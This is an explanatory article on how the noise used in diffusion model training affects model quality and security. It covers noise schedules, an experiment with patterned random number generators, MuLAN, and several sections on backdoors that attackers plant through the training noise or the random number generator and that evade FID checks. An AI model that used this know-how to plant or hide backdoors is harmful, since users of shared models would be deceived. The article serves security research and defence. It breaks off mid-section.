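# How changing the noise in diffusion model training affects performance and security

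## How diffusion models learn from noise, and where that noise can be changed

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that produces new images, video or other data that resemble its training examples. During training, a computer adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy result. After training, the network can start with pure noise and turn it into an image over many small steps. The idea came from thermodynamics, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce images as good as those of rival methods, and sometimes better. Stable Diffusion and many other image and video generators are derived from this method.

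The noise is usually the simplest part of a diffusion model's training method, and it is easy to forget that it is a choice. Developers have changed it to train models faster or to make video steadier. Attackers have used the same mathematics to change it in ways that plant hidden responses in a model that otherwise works normally.

### Training

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers. Ho and colleagues take the usual pixel values of 0 to 255 and rescale them to run from −1 to 1. Call the clean image x_0. The training program draws a second list of the same length, ε, taking every entry separately from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This is independent noise: no entry depends on any other entry, or on the picture. The program then mixes the two lists:

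x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here t is a step number between 1 and T (T = 1000 in the original work), and ᾱ_t, read "alpha-bar", is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the image remains at that step. The noise schedule is the rule that sets the mixture of image and noise at each step. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, step t adds a small amount of noise with variance β_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors 1 − β from step 1 through step t. By step 1000 the multiplier on the image is roughly 0.006, so the image is effectively gone.

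For example, suppose a fairly bright pixel has x_0 = 0.8 and the sampled noise is ε = −0.5. At the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, a little over a third of the way through the schedule above, the image contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the noise contributes 0.866 × (−0.5) = −0.433. The mixture is about −0.03, which is mid-grey.

The network receives the −0.03, the rest of the noisy image and the step number. It never receives the 0.8 or the −0.5. Its task, noise prediction, is to estimate the −0.5, and the training program scores the estimate by squared error:

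L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

In this formula, ε_θ is the network's estimate, θ stands for its adjustable weights, and E means the average over images, steps and draws of noise. An estimate of −0.3 for the pixel above would give an error of (−0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.04. Training repeats the same cycle many times: pick an image and a random step, draw new noise, mix it into the image, have the network estimate the noise, and adjust the weights to shrink the error. Because the noise is new each time, a photograph used a hundred times is mixed with a hundred different draws of noise.

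Some models predict something other than the noise. Because the mixing formula relates x_t, x_0 and ε, and x_t is known, an estimate of either x_0 or ε gives the other. For example, x_t = −0.03 and a noise estimate of −0.5 give x_0 = 0.8. A popular variant called flow matching mixes image and noise in a straight line, x_t = (1−t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1. Its network learns to predict the velocity ε − x_0, which is the direction from image to noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book, proves that the ideal predictions for all these targets convert into one another, so the arguments below also hold for flow-matching models.

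### Generation

Generation runs the other way. The program draws an array of pure noise x_T, the starting noise, and works down from step T to step 1 with this update:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t z

Here α_t = 1 − β_t, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t sets the size of that noise. The expression in brackets subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, the factor in front corrects the scale, and the last term adds new noise at every step except the final one.

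Each correction is small. If the network estimated the noise in the pixel above perfectly, one step would move the pixel from −0.033 to about −0.029, and the fresh noise added afterwards is typically some twenty times larger than that move. A picture emerges because the corrections add up over a thousand steps. A faster method, DDIM, can skip steps and leave out the fresh noise, according to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024). Without the fresh noise, the same model, starting noise and text prompt (if there is one) always give the same picture, so whoever controls the starting noise has a good deal of control over the output.

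The starting noise also has to match the training noise. Ho and colleagues chose their schedule so that the most heavily noised training images would be almost indistinguishable from pure Gaussian noise, because generation starts from pure Gaussian noise. If the training noise is given a different mean or pattern, generation generally has to start from noise with that same mean or pattern. Otherwise, the network's first inputs will be unlike those it was trained on.

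### The best prediction is an average

Many different clean images can lead to the same noisy input, so no network can estimate the noise correctly every time. For example, if a pixel takes only the values 0.8 and −0.4 in the training set, equally often, a noisy value of −0.033 could come from 0.8 with noise of −0.5 or from −0.4 with noise of 0.193. The noise follows a bell curve, so small values are slightly more likely than large ones, and the probabilities are 0.473 for the first case and 0.527 for the second. The estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is the average weighted by these probabilities, 0.473 × (−0.5) + 0.527 × 0.193, or about −0.135, which matches neither possible noise value.

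The general rule is that the best prediction equals E[ε | x_t], the average noise given the noisy input. The proof takes one line. For any guess g, the expected squared error at a given input is

Var(ε | x_t) + (E[ε | x_t] − g)²

and g appears only in the second term, which vanishes when g equals the average. The first term is the ambiguity itself, and no amount of training removes it. In the two-value example it is about 0.12.

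Real training sets work the same way, but with more candidates. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026), a study of memorization in diffusion models, gives the ideal denoiser for a finite training set. This denoiser returns an average of the training images, each weighted by the probability that it produced the noisy input.

Those weights depend on how often each image occurs together with each value of noise. **Any change to how images and noise are paired therefore changes the function the model learns**, even if the images, the network and the loss formula stay the same. More importantly for security, the rule determines the best prediction separately at every input. A trainer can therefore change the prediction for one unusual kind of noisy input and leave it unchanged for all others, provided the two kinds rarely overlap.

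Actual networks only approximate this ideal. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) models a network with limited training as giving the same output for a whole region of neighbouring inputs, so that output is also an average over the region. E[ε | x_t] is therefore best read as the function that training pushes the network towards, and only experiments can show how close a given network gets.

### Five things to change

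Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator rather than a physical source. The generator is a deterministic algorithm that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. Replacing it with another source does not change E[ε | x_t] as long as the new numbers still behave like independent Gaussian draws. If they contain a regularity, the network can use it to tell noise from image and may come to depend on it. The source also matters after training. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forced image generators to produce chosen pictures by corrupting the random number generator, without changing the model's weights.

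The amount of noise at each step is the most familiar thing to adjust. *A Comprehensive Review on Noise Control of Diffusion Model* (Guo, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes linear, cosine, sigmoid, exponential and several other schedules. The cosine schedule changes the mixture slowly near both ends and fastest in the middle. In the single-pixel example, if ᾱ_t is 0.9 instead of 0.25, the same clean value of 0.8 and noise of −0.5 mix to 0.60. A clean value of −0.4 could now produce that result only with noise of 3.1, which almost never occurs. The ambiguity therefore nearly disappears, and the best prediction of the noise moves to about −0.47.

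In theory, changing the schedule has a limited effect. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that relabelling the steps and rescaling the values turns any schedule of this form into any other. The schedule therefore mainly determines how much training the network gets at each ratio of image to noise. This can still matter a great deal when the network's size and training are limited. Guo and colleagues warn that using one schedule for images of different resolutions can lose information, and some methods, such as MuLAN, learn the schedule during training.

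A developer can also change the pairing of noise with images. For example, with the earlier pixel values of 0.8 and −0.4, the program could sort the noise by size. Draws beyond ±0.67, which are half of the total, would always go to the bright pixel, and the rest to the dark one. Inspecting the noise or the images separately would not reveal the change, because the noise as a whole would still be a standard Gaussian and the images would be unaltered. Yet the input −0.033 could now only come from −0.4 with noise of 0.193. The bright pixel would need noise of −0.5 to produce that input, and it no longer receives noise within ±0.67. The best prediction therefore changes from −0.135 to 0.193, and the leftover error at that input falls from 0.12 to zero.

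Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows more generally that the same images and noise can be paired in many ways that give the network different functions to learn. A good pairing leaves a simple function, while a bad one makes the network average directions that contradict each other. The sorting rule above is deliberately crude and would cause trouble at generation time, when there is no clean image to sort by.

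Noise can also be changed by correlating its values, and the effect is easiest to see in video. If a pixel is 0.8 in one frame and 0.7 in the next, separate noise for each frame obscures the small difference. If both frames receive the same noise, subtracting one noisy frame from the other cancels the noise and leaves √ᾱ_t × 0.1, from which the network can recover the true difference exactly. Each frame on its own still contains ordinary Gaussian noise. Correlations between neighbouring pixels or between colour channels also change the learned function, because one noise value then carries information about another.

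Last comes the mean of the noise, which is normally zero. A common way to move it is to add a fixed pattern μ that grows as the image fades:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + (1−√ᾱ_t) μ + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

At the noisiest step, the image is gone and only noise centred on μ remains, so generation must also start from noise centred on μ. *RayFlow* (2025) uses this formula harmlessly, with a separate mean for each image, to speed up generation. BadDiffusion, an early backdoor attack, uses a formula of the same form with a trigger in place of μ. A shifted mean is therefore not evidence of bad intent. Judging intent requires knowing which image the training program paired with the shift.

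### Backdoors, and who can plant one

A backdoor is a hidden response, planted during training, that appears only when a trigger is present. In the attacks on noise the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. The target is the image, or class of images, that the model then produces. Truong and colleagues stress that on ordinary inputs the model goes on behaving normally, which is why users seldom notice, and the averaging rule explains how that is possible: triggered inputs lie in a region of their own, where the attacker has changed the answer. (Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan.)

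The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. Most papers measure it against the whole training set, but *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) measures it against only the class under attack. On CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, altering 500 images in one class is a poison rate of 1 per cent by the first measure and 10 per cent by the second.

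An attacker needs more access to alter the training noise than to add bad images to a dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. It treats control of the source code as a further capability and gives the random number generator as an example of code an attacker might modify. Noise is not part of the dataset. Someone who only supplies data chooses x_0 and its caption, and the training program later draws ε on a different machine and scores the network against it. A supplier of bad data can still teach a model to respond to a particular word, but cannot tie a target to a pattern in the noise.

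That leaves a fairly short list of people:

- the trainer, including a contractor who trains a model on a customer's behalf
- a service that fine-tunes an existing model, meaning that it trains it further on new data
- a publisher who alters a model's weights and offers the result for download
- an insider with access to the training code.

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that this stronger assumption is realistic where companies outsource training or an attacker compromises a supplier. The paper also makes the assumption for a practical reason, which is that a standard data-poisoning attack did not work on the text models it studies. These models hide words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

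Downloads are probably the easiest route for an attacker. Truong and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a backdoored model and posts it on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, where other people use it or build on it. Safer file formats do not help much. SafeTensors, a format for model weights, prevents hidden code from running when the file is opened, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that it does not prevent malicious behaviour in the weights themselves. The same survey found no standard way to verify a model's integrity across sharing sites.

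An attacker who plants a backdoor still needs someone to trigger it. Aiken and colleagues argue that attacks through the starting noise have little practical value because an outsider cannot access the noise that a victim's own computer draws. This objection is strong when someone runs a downloaded model with trusted software, but weaker in other settings. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), one early attack assumed access to both training and sampling, and a publisher who supplies generation code along with the weights has nearly that much access. Truong and colleagues also describe an attacker who backdoors a company's public model and then publishes the trigger, so that anyone can make the company's product generate offensive images.

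Aiken and colleagues propose an attack that needs no outside trigger. In their scenario, a victim downloads a model to generate extra training images, such as images of traffic signs, and the model inserts malicious examples of one class at a rate the attacker set in advance. Those examples then harm the sign classifier that the victim trains on the images.

### How researchers measure the results

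The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, using features that an image-recognition network extracts from both. A lower score is better. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) does the same for video, with features that also reflect motion. The attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that match the target.

None of these numbers means much without knowing how it was measured. Ho and colleagues' best CIFAR10 model scored an FID of 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Changes in training can move the score much further. The same kind of noise-predicting network scored 13.51 when the researchers kept the theoretically derived weighting of the steps, which the simple loss above leaves out. FID alone is nearly useless as a security check, because testers normally compute it on outputs from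 ordinary starting noise, which does not trigger a well-made backdoor. Attackers rely on this, and Aiken and colleagues include a barely changed FID among their attacker's aims. The meaning of attack success rate also varies between papers. Aiken and colleagues measure it on the classifiers that victims train with the poisoned images, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of papers that count matching pictures.

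## Training on patterned random numbers: an experiment from 2026

Even a small training run uses billions of random numbers, most of them for the noise. Developers assume that these numbers behave like independent Gaussian draws. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, trained small diffusion models with noise from number generators whose output contains patterns, and the networks learned the patterns. The models could then score better on the training task while generating much worse pictures.

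### Two ways to lower the loss

A network that predicts noise receives only a mixture of image and noise, so information about either part helps it make the prediction. It usually improves by learning what the images look like. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are almost always black, which is −1 on the scale used above. If a corner pixel in the mixture is −0.9 at the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, the image almost certainly contributed −0.5. The noise must then be (−0.9 + 0.5)/0.866, or about −0.46.

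The other way is to learn the noise. One of the generators in the study is the logistic map, which computes each number from the previous one, for example by the rule x_{n+1} = 3.8 x_n (1 − x_n). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.798, then 0.613, then 0.902. The sequence looks erratic, but each number determines the next. When a program fills a noise array with such a sequence, pixel by pixel, a good estimate of the noise in one pixel narrows down the noise in its neighbour, whatever the picture shows.

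Both ways follow from the averaging rule, because a pattern in the noise, like a regularity in the images, rules out many of the combinations that could have produced the input. Deng and colleagues set out to test whether an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, would find the pattern, which can't be determined from the rule alone. They call noise that a network can exploit "learnable input". They also point out that the two ways interact, since a better guess about the image improves the guess about the noise, and vice versa.

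### Building noise with a pattern

Most of the generators are short formulas, as the logistic map is, and use sines or weighted sums of earlier numbers. A more realistic one reimplements random(), a function in the standard C library of most Linux systems. It produces each new number by adding the two numbers that came 3 and 31 places earlier. The independent noise used for comparison came from the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library.

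The raw output of such a formula does not follow a bell curve, and a network might react to that instead of to the order of the numbers. Deng and colleagues therefore replaced each value with the Gaussian value of the same rank. For example, a number that exceeds 90 per cent of a generator's output becomes about 1.28, which exceeds 90 per cent of Gaussian draws. This makes a histogram of the noise look normal but keeps the numbers in the same order, so the noise is unusual only in its sequence.

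Two formulas failed before training began. One version of the logistic map produced a value so close to 0.5 that the computer rounded the next value to exactly 1, and every number after that was 0.

The rest of the method was conventional. Training used the standard noise-prediction loss and the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, and sampling used DDIM with 100 steps and no fresh noise. Generation began from ordinary noise unless the test required otherwise.

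### Locating the effect

Training uses random numbers to generate noise, set the network's initial weights, order the images and choose the steps. Deng and colleagues used a patterned generator for all of these, for only the noise, or for everything except the noise. When they used it for only the noise, the loss fell about as far as when they used it for everything, and the pictures were about as bad. When they used it for everything except the noise, both the loss and the pictures stayed close to those from independent noise.

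That points to the noise, but a lower loss on real images could still mean that the network had learned the images better. So the researchers replaced the images with fresh random values, spread evenly between −1 and 1, which left the network nothing to learn about the image except that range. This also made it possible to calculate the lowest loss any network could reach with independent noise.

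Since the pixels are unrelated, one pixel is enough for the calculation. Its noisy value is

x = a u + b e

where u is the random image value, e is the Gaussian noise, a = √ᾱ_t and b = √(1−ᾱ_t). Because u lies between −1 and 1, the noise must lie between l = (x − a)/b and r = (x + a)/b. Within those bounds it follows the bell curve, cut off at both ends. The best prediction is the mean of this truncated curve,

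m_t(x) = [φ(l) − φ(r)] / [Φ(r) − Φ(l)]

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The noise has variance 1, and the best prediction accounts for E[m_t(x)²] of it, so the error left at step t is 1 − E[m_t(x)²].

When ᾱ_t = 0.25 and x = −0.033, the noise must lie between about −0.62 and 0.54, the best prediction is about −0.03, and the leftover error is about 0.11. This error is close to 1 at the least noisy steps, because the noise is too faint to separate from a random image, and close to 0 at the noisiest steps, because the input is nearly all noise. The lowest achievable error, averaged over all 1,000 steps, is 0.1840.

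The researchers then trained and tested networks with different combinations of noise:

| Noise in training | Noise in testing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 0.1874 (MNIST-sized arrays), 0.1873 (CIFAR10-sized arrays) |
| Patterned | New noise from the same generator | Could fall below 0.1840 |
| Patterned | Independent | Above the level for independent noise |
| Independent | Patterned | Close to 0.1840 |

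The second row matters most because its networks beat a limit that no network can beat on independent noise, and they did so without help from the random images.

The last two rows are less surprising. No network can achieve an average error below 0.1840 on independent noise, so one trained on patterned noise can at best match that limit when tested there. The other row covers training on independent noise and testing on patterned noise. The ideal network for independent noise treats each pixel separately, so its average error depends only on the distribution of single values, which the researchers had already matched to the bell curve.

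In the first row, which is relevant to ordinary practice, the loss with NumPy's generator ended about 2 per cent above the limit. This suggests that these networks did not learn any usable pattern in the generator's output.

One loophole remained. If the conversion to a bell curve was imperfect, a network might gain from the odd distribution of values and not from their order. Deng and colleagues closed it by writing out the whole stream of noise for a run, shuffling it, and training on the same values in the new order. Most of the advantage disappeared on both datasets, and the MNIST pictures recovered to roughly the quality that independent noise gives. **The order of the numbers was therefore doing most of the work.**

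### Better loss, worse pictures

The falling test loss, normally a good sign, was misleading here. A developer who measured it only with noise from the generator used in training could have preferred the models that made the worst pictures. Measuring the loss again with noise from a trusted generator would have exposed the problem.

Part of the damage arose at generation time, because the network had come to rely on patterns that ordinary starting noise does not contain. When Deng and colleagues changed only the starting noise, drawing it from the same generator as the training noise, the sample pictures improved. They showed this for random() and for a formula that multiplies the previous number by about 3.9, adds a constant and keeps the fractional part.

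The recovery shows that a pattern learned in training can later work as a cue in the starting noise. A backdoor trigger works the same way, though nobody had attached a target to the pattern in this experiment. The recovery does not make patterned noise a good way to generate pictures.

A second plausible cause, with weaker support, is that a network that can lower its loss by exploiting the noise may gain less from learning the images. In another test, the researchers added two terms to the loss. One rewards predictions that stay consistent along the path from noise to image, and the other compares the network's estimate of the clean image with the true one. The sample pictures improved even with ordinary starting noise. Because the researchers added both terms together, the result does not show which one helped, or whether either made the network learn the images instead of the noise.

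### A run that learned its own noise

Results varied between runs for one generator, which multiplies a sine by 8, adds a constant and keeps the fractional part. Deng and colleagues trained three models with it on real MNIST images and three on real CIFAR10 images, each with a different seed. Five of the six runs followed similar paths, but the second CIFAR10 run departed from them late in training. It ended with a training loss of about 0.022 and a test loss of about 0.048 on noise from the same formula with another seed. At that point, the training loss was still falling and the test loss was rising.

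The split began only after the CIFAR10 run had used more noise than an entire MNIST run, which uses about 1.4 billion noise values. A full CIFAR10 run uses about 5.9 billion. The split looks like overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new data. The other two CIFAR10 runs used the same images and did not split, so the noise is a more likely cause than the images. Deng and colleagues suggest that the network specialized in the particular stretch of numbers it had received.

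A simpler version of the same idea is that the numbers began to repeat. Any formula that computes each number from the last must eventually enter a loop, because a computer can store only finitely many values. A loop in the training noise that the test noise did not share could produce this split. It would also violate the usual assumption that the program adds new noise to a photograph each time it uses it. The paper does not establish which explanation is right, and one run out of three is weak evidence.

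### How far the result carries

The basic finding is convincing because the test results are consistent. The effect follows the noise, persists when the images are removed and mostly disappears when the order is destroyed. The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. The networks were small, and the main comparisons come from the first of three runs. The evidence on picture quality consists largely of sample pictures, without FID scores to measure how much quality the models lost or regained.

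The patterns were also much cruder than any in a modern default generator. *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results* (Antunes, 2025) compared seven generators on other machine learning tasks, with 30 runs for each. One notoriously bad generator cut accuracy on MNIST classification from about 97.5 to 94.4 per cent in one program, but made no significant difference in another program for the same task. The high-quality generators were interchangeable throughout. This is consistent with the diffusion experiments, in which NumPy's generator had no visible effect, although Antunes did not test diffusion models.

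Deng and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks might find subtler patterns. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can already learn to predict some generators. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao and colleagues trained them to continue sequences from simple generators with up to 2³² possible values. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extended this to PCG, the family of generators that includes NumPy's default. After seeing 512 numbers from a sequence, the model predicted the next one with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

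Those were miniature versions with 16 bits of internal state, whereas NumPy's generator has 128. A diffusion network also has a different task, because it estimates the noise already in its input rather than predicting the next number. Still, computer-generated noise is "independent" only in that the network cannot find the pattern.

Deng and colleagues also argue that the same account explains Immiscible Diffusion, which matches noise to similar images, PYoCo, which shares noise between video frames, and TrojDiff, which plants a trigger in the noise. The account must apply in the sense that all three methods change what the best prediction is, but it may not explain their results. Deng and colleagues ran no experiments on these methods, and they concede, for instance, that faster training with Immiscible Diffusion does not reveal how the network uses the new pairing. Another important difference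 is that Immiscible Diffusion and TrojDiff work by linking the noise to the images, whereas the patterned generators produced noise without reference to them.

### Random number generators as a point of attack

If a network can learn from a faulty random number generator, an attacker might want to supply one. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) surveyed the generators in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and other machine learning software. They found no framework that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators. Most only check that the same seed gives the same numbers, or that the numbers match the algorithm's expected output. They also found some poor choices of seed, such as the fixed piece of text that Keras uses by default.

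Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on randomness in training, mainly against classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), planted backdoors by changing only the order in which a model saw its training data. Yuan, Oprea and Tan, in *Dropout Attacks* (2023), manipulated dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They cut the precision for one class of images from 81.7 to 47.1 per cent without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

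A patterned generator did little harm to diffusion training when it controlled only the initial weights, the choice of steps and the order of the images, but its patterns were unrelated to the data. These attacks suggest that someone who chose the order deliberately could do more harm.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked a safety check that adds Gaussian noise to an image thousands of times to estimate how much the image can be tampered with before a classifier's answer changes. They altered NumPy's random number generator, which made the check overstate this amount by up to 81 times.

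That figure is the worst case for a single image, and it comes from a crude version that makes all the noise positive, which statistical tests detect easily. The two versions that were hardest to detect reached at most 18 and 6 times. The most effective of NIST's standard tests needed samples of more than 100,000 bits to detect those two reliably, although the recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits.

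Standard tests might be even less useful for diffusion training. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that replaces unsafe random functions in PyTorch and can also test the numbers while a program runs. In one example with an image classifier, replacement alone raised the time for one pass through the data from 15 to 22 seconds, and continuous testing raised it to 132. For Gaussian noise, the tests check whether the values in each batch of 100 numbers follow the right distribution. The noise that Deng and colleagues used would probably pass most of the time, since its values follow the bell curve and only their order is wrong. Tests for order exist, but they check for particular kinds of pattern and can miss others.

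Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed method on the agreed data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. Their proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer.

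*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to a class of deep networks by changing only how the trainer draws the first layer's random weights. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The proof requires the random first layer to stay fixed during training and the other layers to meet strict conditions. Both results concern random choices inside the network, not the noise in diffusion training.

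Work on diffusion models has concentrated on what happens after training. You et al. described an attack that replaces the random numbers at generation time, and restored normal variety by taking the starting noise from a trusted hardware source. This defence would not repair a model whose weights already contain a backdoor. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty et al. (2025) found a privacy problem in several popular image generators, which choose their starting noise from at most 2³² possibilities, few enough to try them all. The researchers recovered the seeds of about 95 per cent of the images they tested from a public site, in 140 minutes each, and used them to help reconstruct the users' prompts.

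None of these studies planted a backdoor in a diffusion model by corrupting the random number generator during training. Deng and colleagues come closest by showing that a network can learn to depend on a pattern in the noise and respond to it later. But a backdoor also needs a target, and a generator normally produces noise without access to the image. Corrupting the generator alone therefore seems more likely to spoil a model than to make it produce a chosen picture. An attacker who wants a particular picture could more easily change the training code, which handles both the image and the noise.

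Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three protections for customers who outsource training. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several independent servers can generate them jointly. In principle, all three could cover diffusion noise. However, they work only if the trainer also proves that it carried out the whole computation correctly, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also assume that the customer knows which training method to ask for. A contractor hired for its expertise chooses the method, so it could leave the random number generator alone and alter the noise in the next line of code.

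## Noise schedules learned from the data: MuLAN

The amount of noise is the easiest thing to change in that code, and developers have been adjusting it since the first successful models, initially with schedules chosen by hand. Newer methods learn the schedule from the training data. One of them, MuLAN (multivariate learned adaptive noise), learns a separate schedule for every pixel.

### Schedules chosen by hand

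Ho and colleagues' linear schedule works well for large images but wastes steps on small ones. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that small images were almost pure noise throughout the last quarter of the schedule. A model trained with the linear schedule on 64 × 64 images could skip up to a fifth of its generation steps, starting with the noisiest, without producing much worse images.

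Image size matters because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph have nearly the same value. Averaging 16 such pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, so the picture stays visible at noise levels that would hide a single pixel. In a shrunken copy, one pixel replaces those 16, so the picture disappears at a lower noise level.

Nichol and Dhariwal replaced the linear schedule with a cosine:

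ᾱ_t = f(t)/f(0), where f(t) = cos²( (t/T + s)/(1 + s) · π/2 ) and s = 0.008

Halfway through the noising process, ᾱ_t is about 0.49 under the cosine schedule and about 0.08 under the linear one. Nichol and Dhariwal picked the cosine function for its shape and expected similar functions to work as well. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64, the change improved the FID from 31.3 to 27.0 with the same amount of training. On CIFAR10, the FID got slightly worse, from 2.90 to 3.05.

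Step numbers are a poor way to compare schedules, since step 500 means something different in each. The signal-to-noise ratio is better:

SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

It is 9 when ᾱ_t = 0.9, one third when ᾱ_t = 0.25, and about 0.00004 at the end of the linear schedule.

### Why the shape of a schedule can drop out

In *Variational Diffusion Models*, Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) judged their models by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to images it has not seen. A model that assigns a higher probability could compress those images into fewer bits, so researchers report likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits for each colour value of each pixel. An uncompressed image uses 8. The exact figure is hard to calculate, so training uses an upper bound on it.

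In the limit of infinitely many steps, the part of the bound that comes from denoising is

L = ½ ∫ E‖x_0 − x̂(x_v, v)‖² dv, taken from SNR_min to SNR_max

where v is the signal-to-noise ratio, x_v is the noisy image at that ratio and x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean image. This is the area under a curve, with the ratio on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical one. The schedule sets how fast the process moves along the horizontal axis, and the area does not depend on the speed. Only the two ends matter. The proof is a change of variable, which *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out in detail, and it assumes that every pixel has the same signal-to-noise ratio at any given moment.

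The clean end of the schedule has a large effect on the model's likelihood score. When Kingma and colleagues kept the linear schedule's range, which stops at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3,000, their model needed more than 4 bits per dimension. There, the noise is still more than two grey levels wide, so the finest details of the image stay uncertain. When the model learned its own endpoints, the upper one settled near 600,000, where the noise is about a sixth of a grey level.

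The schedule's shape between its endpoints affects how easily the model trains. The training program estimates the area from random samples, usually one noise level per image. If a schedule passes quickly through a range where the error contributes a lot, few samples land there and each gets a large weight, so the estimate has high variance. Kingma and colleagues trained a small extra network to find the shape that reduced this variance most. With the same endpoints, their schedule, the linear one and the cosine one all gave a bound of 2.66 bits on CIFAR10, but the variance was 0.53 for the learned schedule and more than 31 for the other two.

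Image quality also depends on how much weight training gives to each noise level. The CIFAR10 model that Kingma and colleagues tuned for likelihood had an FID of 7.41, and switching to Ho and colleagues' weighting improved it to 4.0. The simple loss from 2020 weights every step equally, so changing the schedule also changes the weight on each signal-to-noise ratio. This is how the cosine schedule could change the FID even though, in theory, a schedule's shape does not affect the bound.

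### A different route for every pixel

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise*, dropped the assumption of a single noise level. In MuLAN, one pixel may lose its signal early and another late. The state of the process is then no longer a point on a line, but a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the schedule is a route through that space. The denoising part of the bound becomes a line integral:

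L = −½ ∫ Σ_i E(x_{0,i} − x̂_i)² · ν_i′(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to 1

Here ν_i is the signal-to-noise ratio of pixel i and ν_i′ is its rate of change, which is negative because noise increases. Two noise schedules that start and end at the same signal-to-noise ratios can now give different losses.

For example, suppose that pixels A and B always share one value, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. An ideal denoiser combines the two noisy copies, and its squared error on either pixel is 1/(1 + a + b), where a and b are the signal-to-noise ratios of A and B. A flawed network might use A to help estimate B, but fail to use B to help estimate A. Its error on B is still 1/(1 + a + b), but its error on A is 1/(1 + a). If both ratios fall from 1 to 0, the integral comes to:

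| Order in which the pixels lose their signal | Flawed network | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| B first, then A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both together | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| A first, then B | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The flawed network does best when B is noised first, because A is still clear enough to help with B. An ordinary schedule is limited to the middle row.

The last column is constant because, with an ideal denoiser, the total averaged over the data always equals the information that the noise destroys, which depends only on where the route begins and ends. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the bound nearly always depends on the route. This is reasonable to expect for real networks, because they make avoidable errors. A learned schedule then lowers the bound by choosing a route on which a particular network makes smaller errors, so a better network would benefit less from it.

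### Keeping the answer out of the schedule

The best noise schedule may differ from one image to the next. It can't be computed from the clean image, because that image doesn't exist yet at generation time.

The schedule can also leak information about the image. If the program lets bright pixels keep their signal longer, and the network receives the schedule, the network can infer from it which pixels are bright. Its training error would be very low, but this skill would be useless for generation.

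Sahoo and colleagues tested a version in which the network had to work out the image-dependent part of the schedule. Its bound was worse than that of VDM, the model from *Variational Diffusion Models*. It got even worse as they raised the number of steps from 1,000 to 100,000, whereas VDM improves with more steps. This happens because a wrong guess about the schedule gives each generation step slightly the wrong variance, and these penalties add up over more steps.

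MuLAN instead passes a short summary of the image through a latent variable z, a list of 50 yes-or-no values of which 15 are "yes". In training:

1. An encoder network reads the clean image and picks z.
2. A small second network turns z into a noise curve for each pixel.
3. The program adds noise according to those curves.
4. The denoising network receives the noisy image, the time and z, and estimates the noise.

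To generate a sample, the program draws z at random, computes the curves from it and gives the same z to the denoiser. The denoiser therefore always has the information it used in training.

Each curve is a fifth-degree polynomial in time, and all the curves share the same two endpoints. The slope of each curve is a perfect square, so a pixel never regains signal as t increases. The encoder adds only about 10 per cent to the number of parameters.

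The bound also charges for whatever z reveals:

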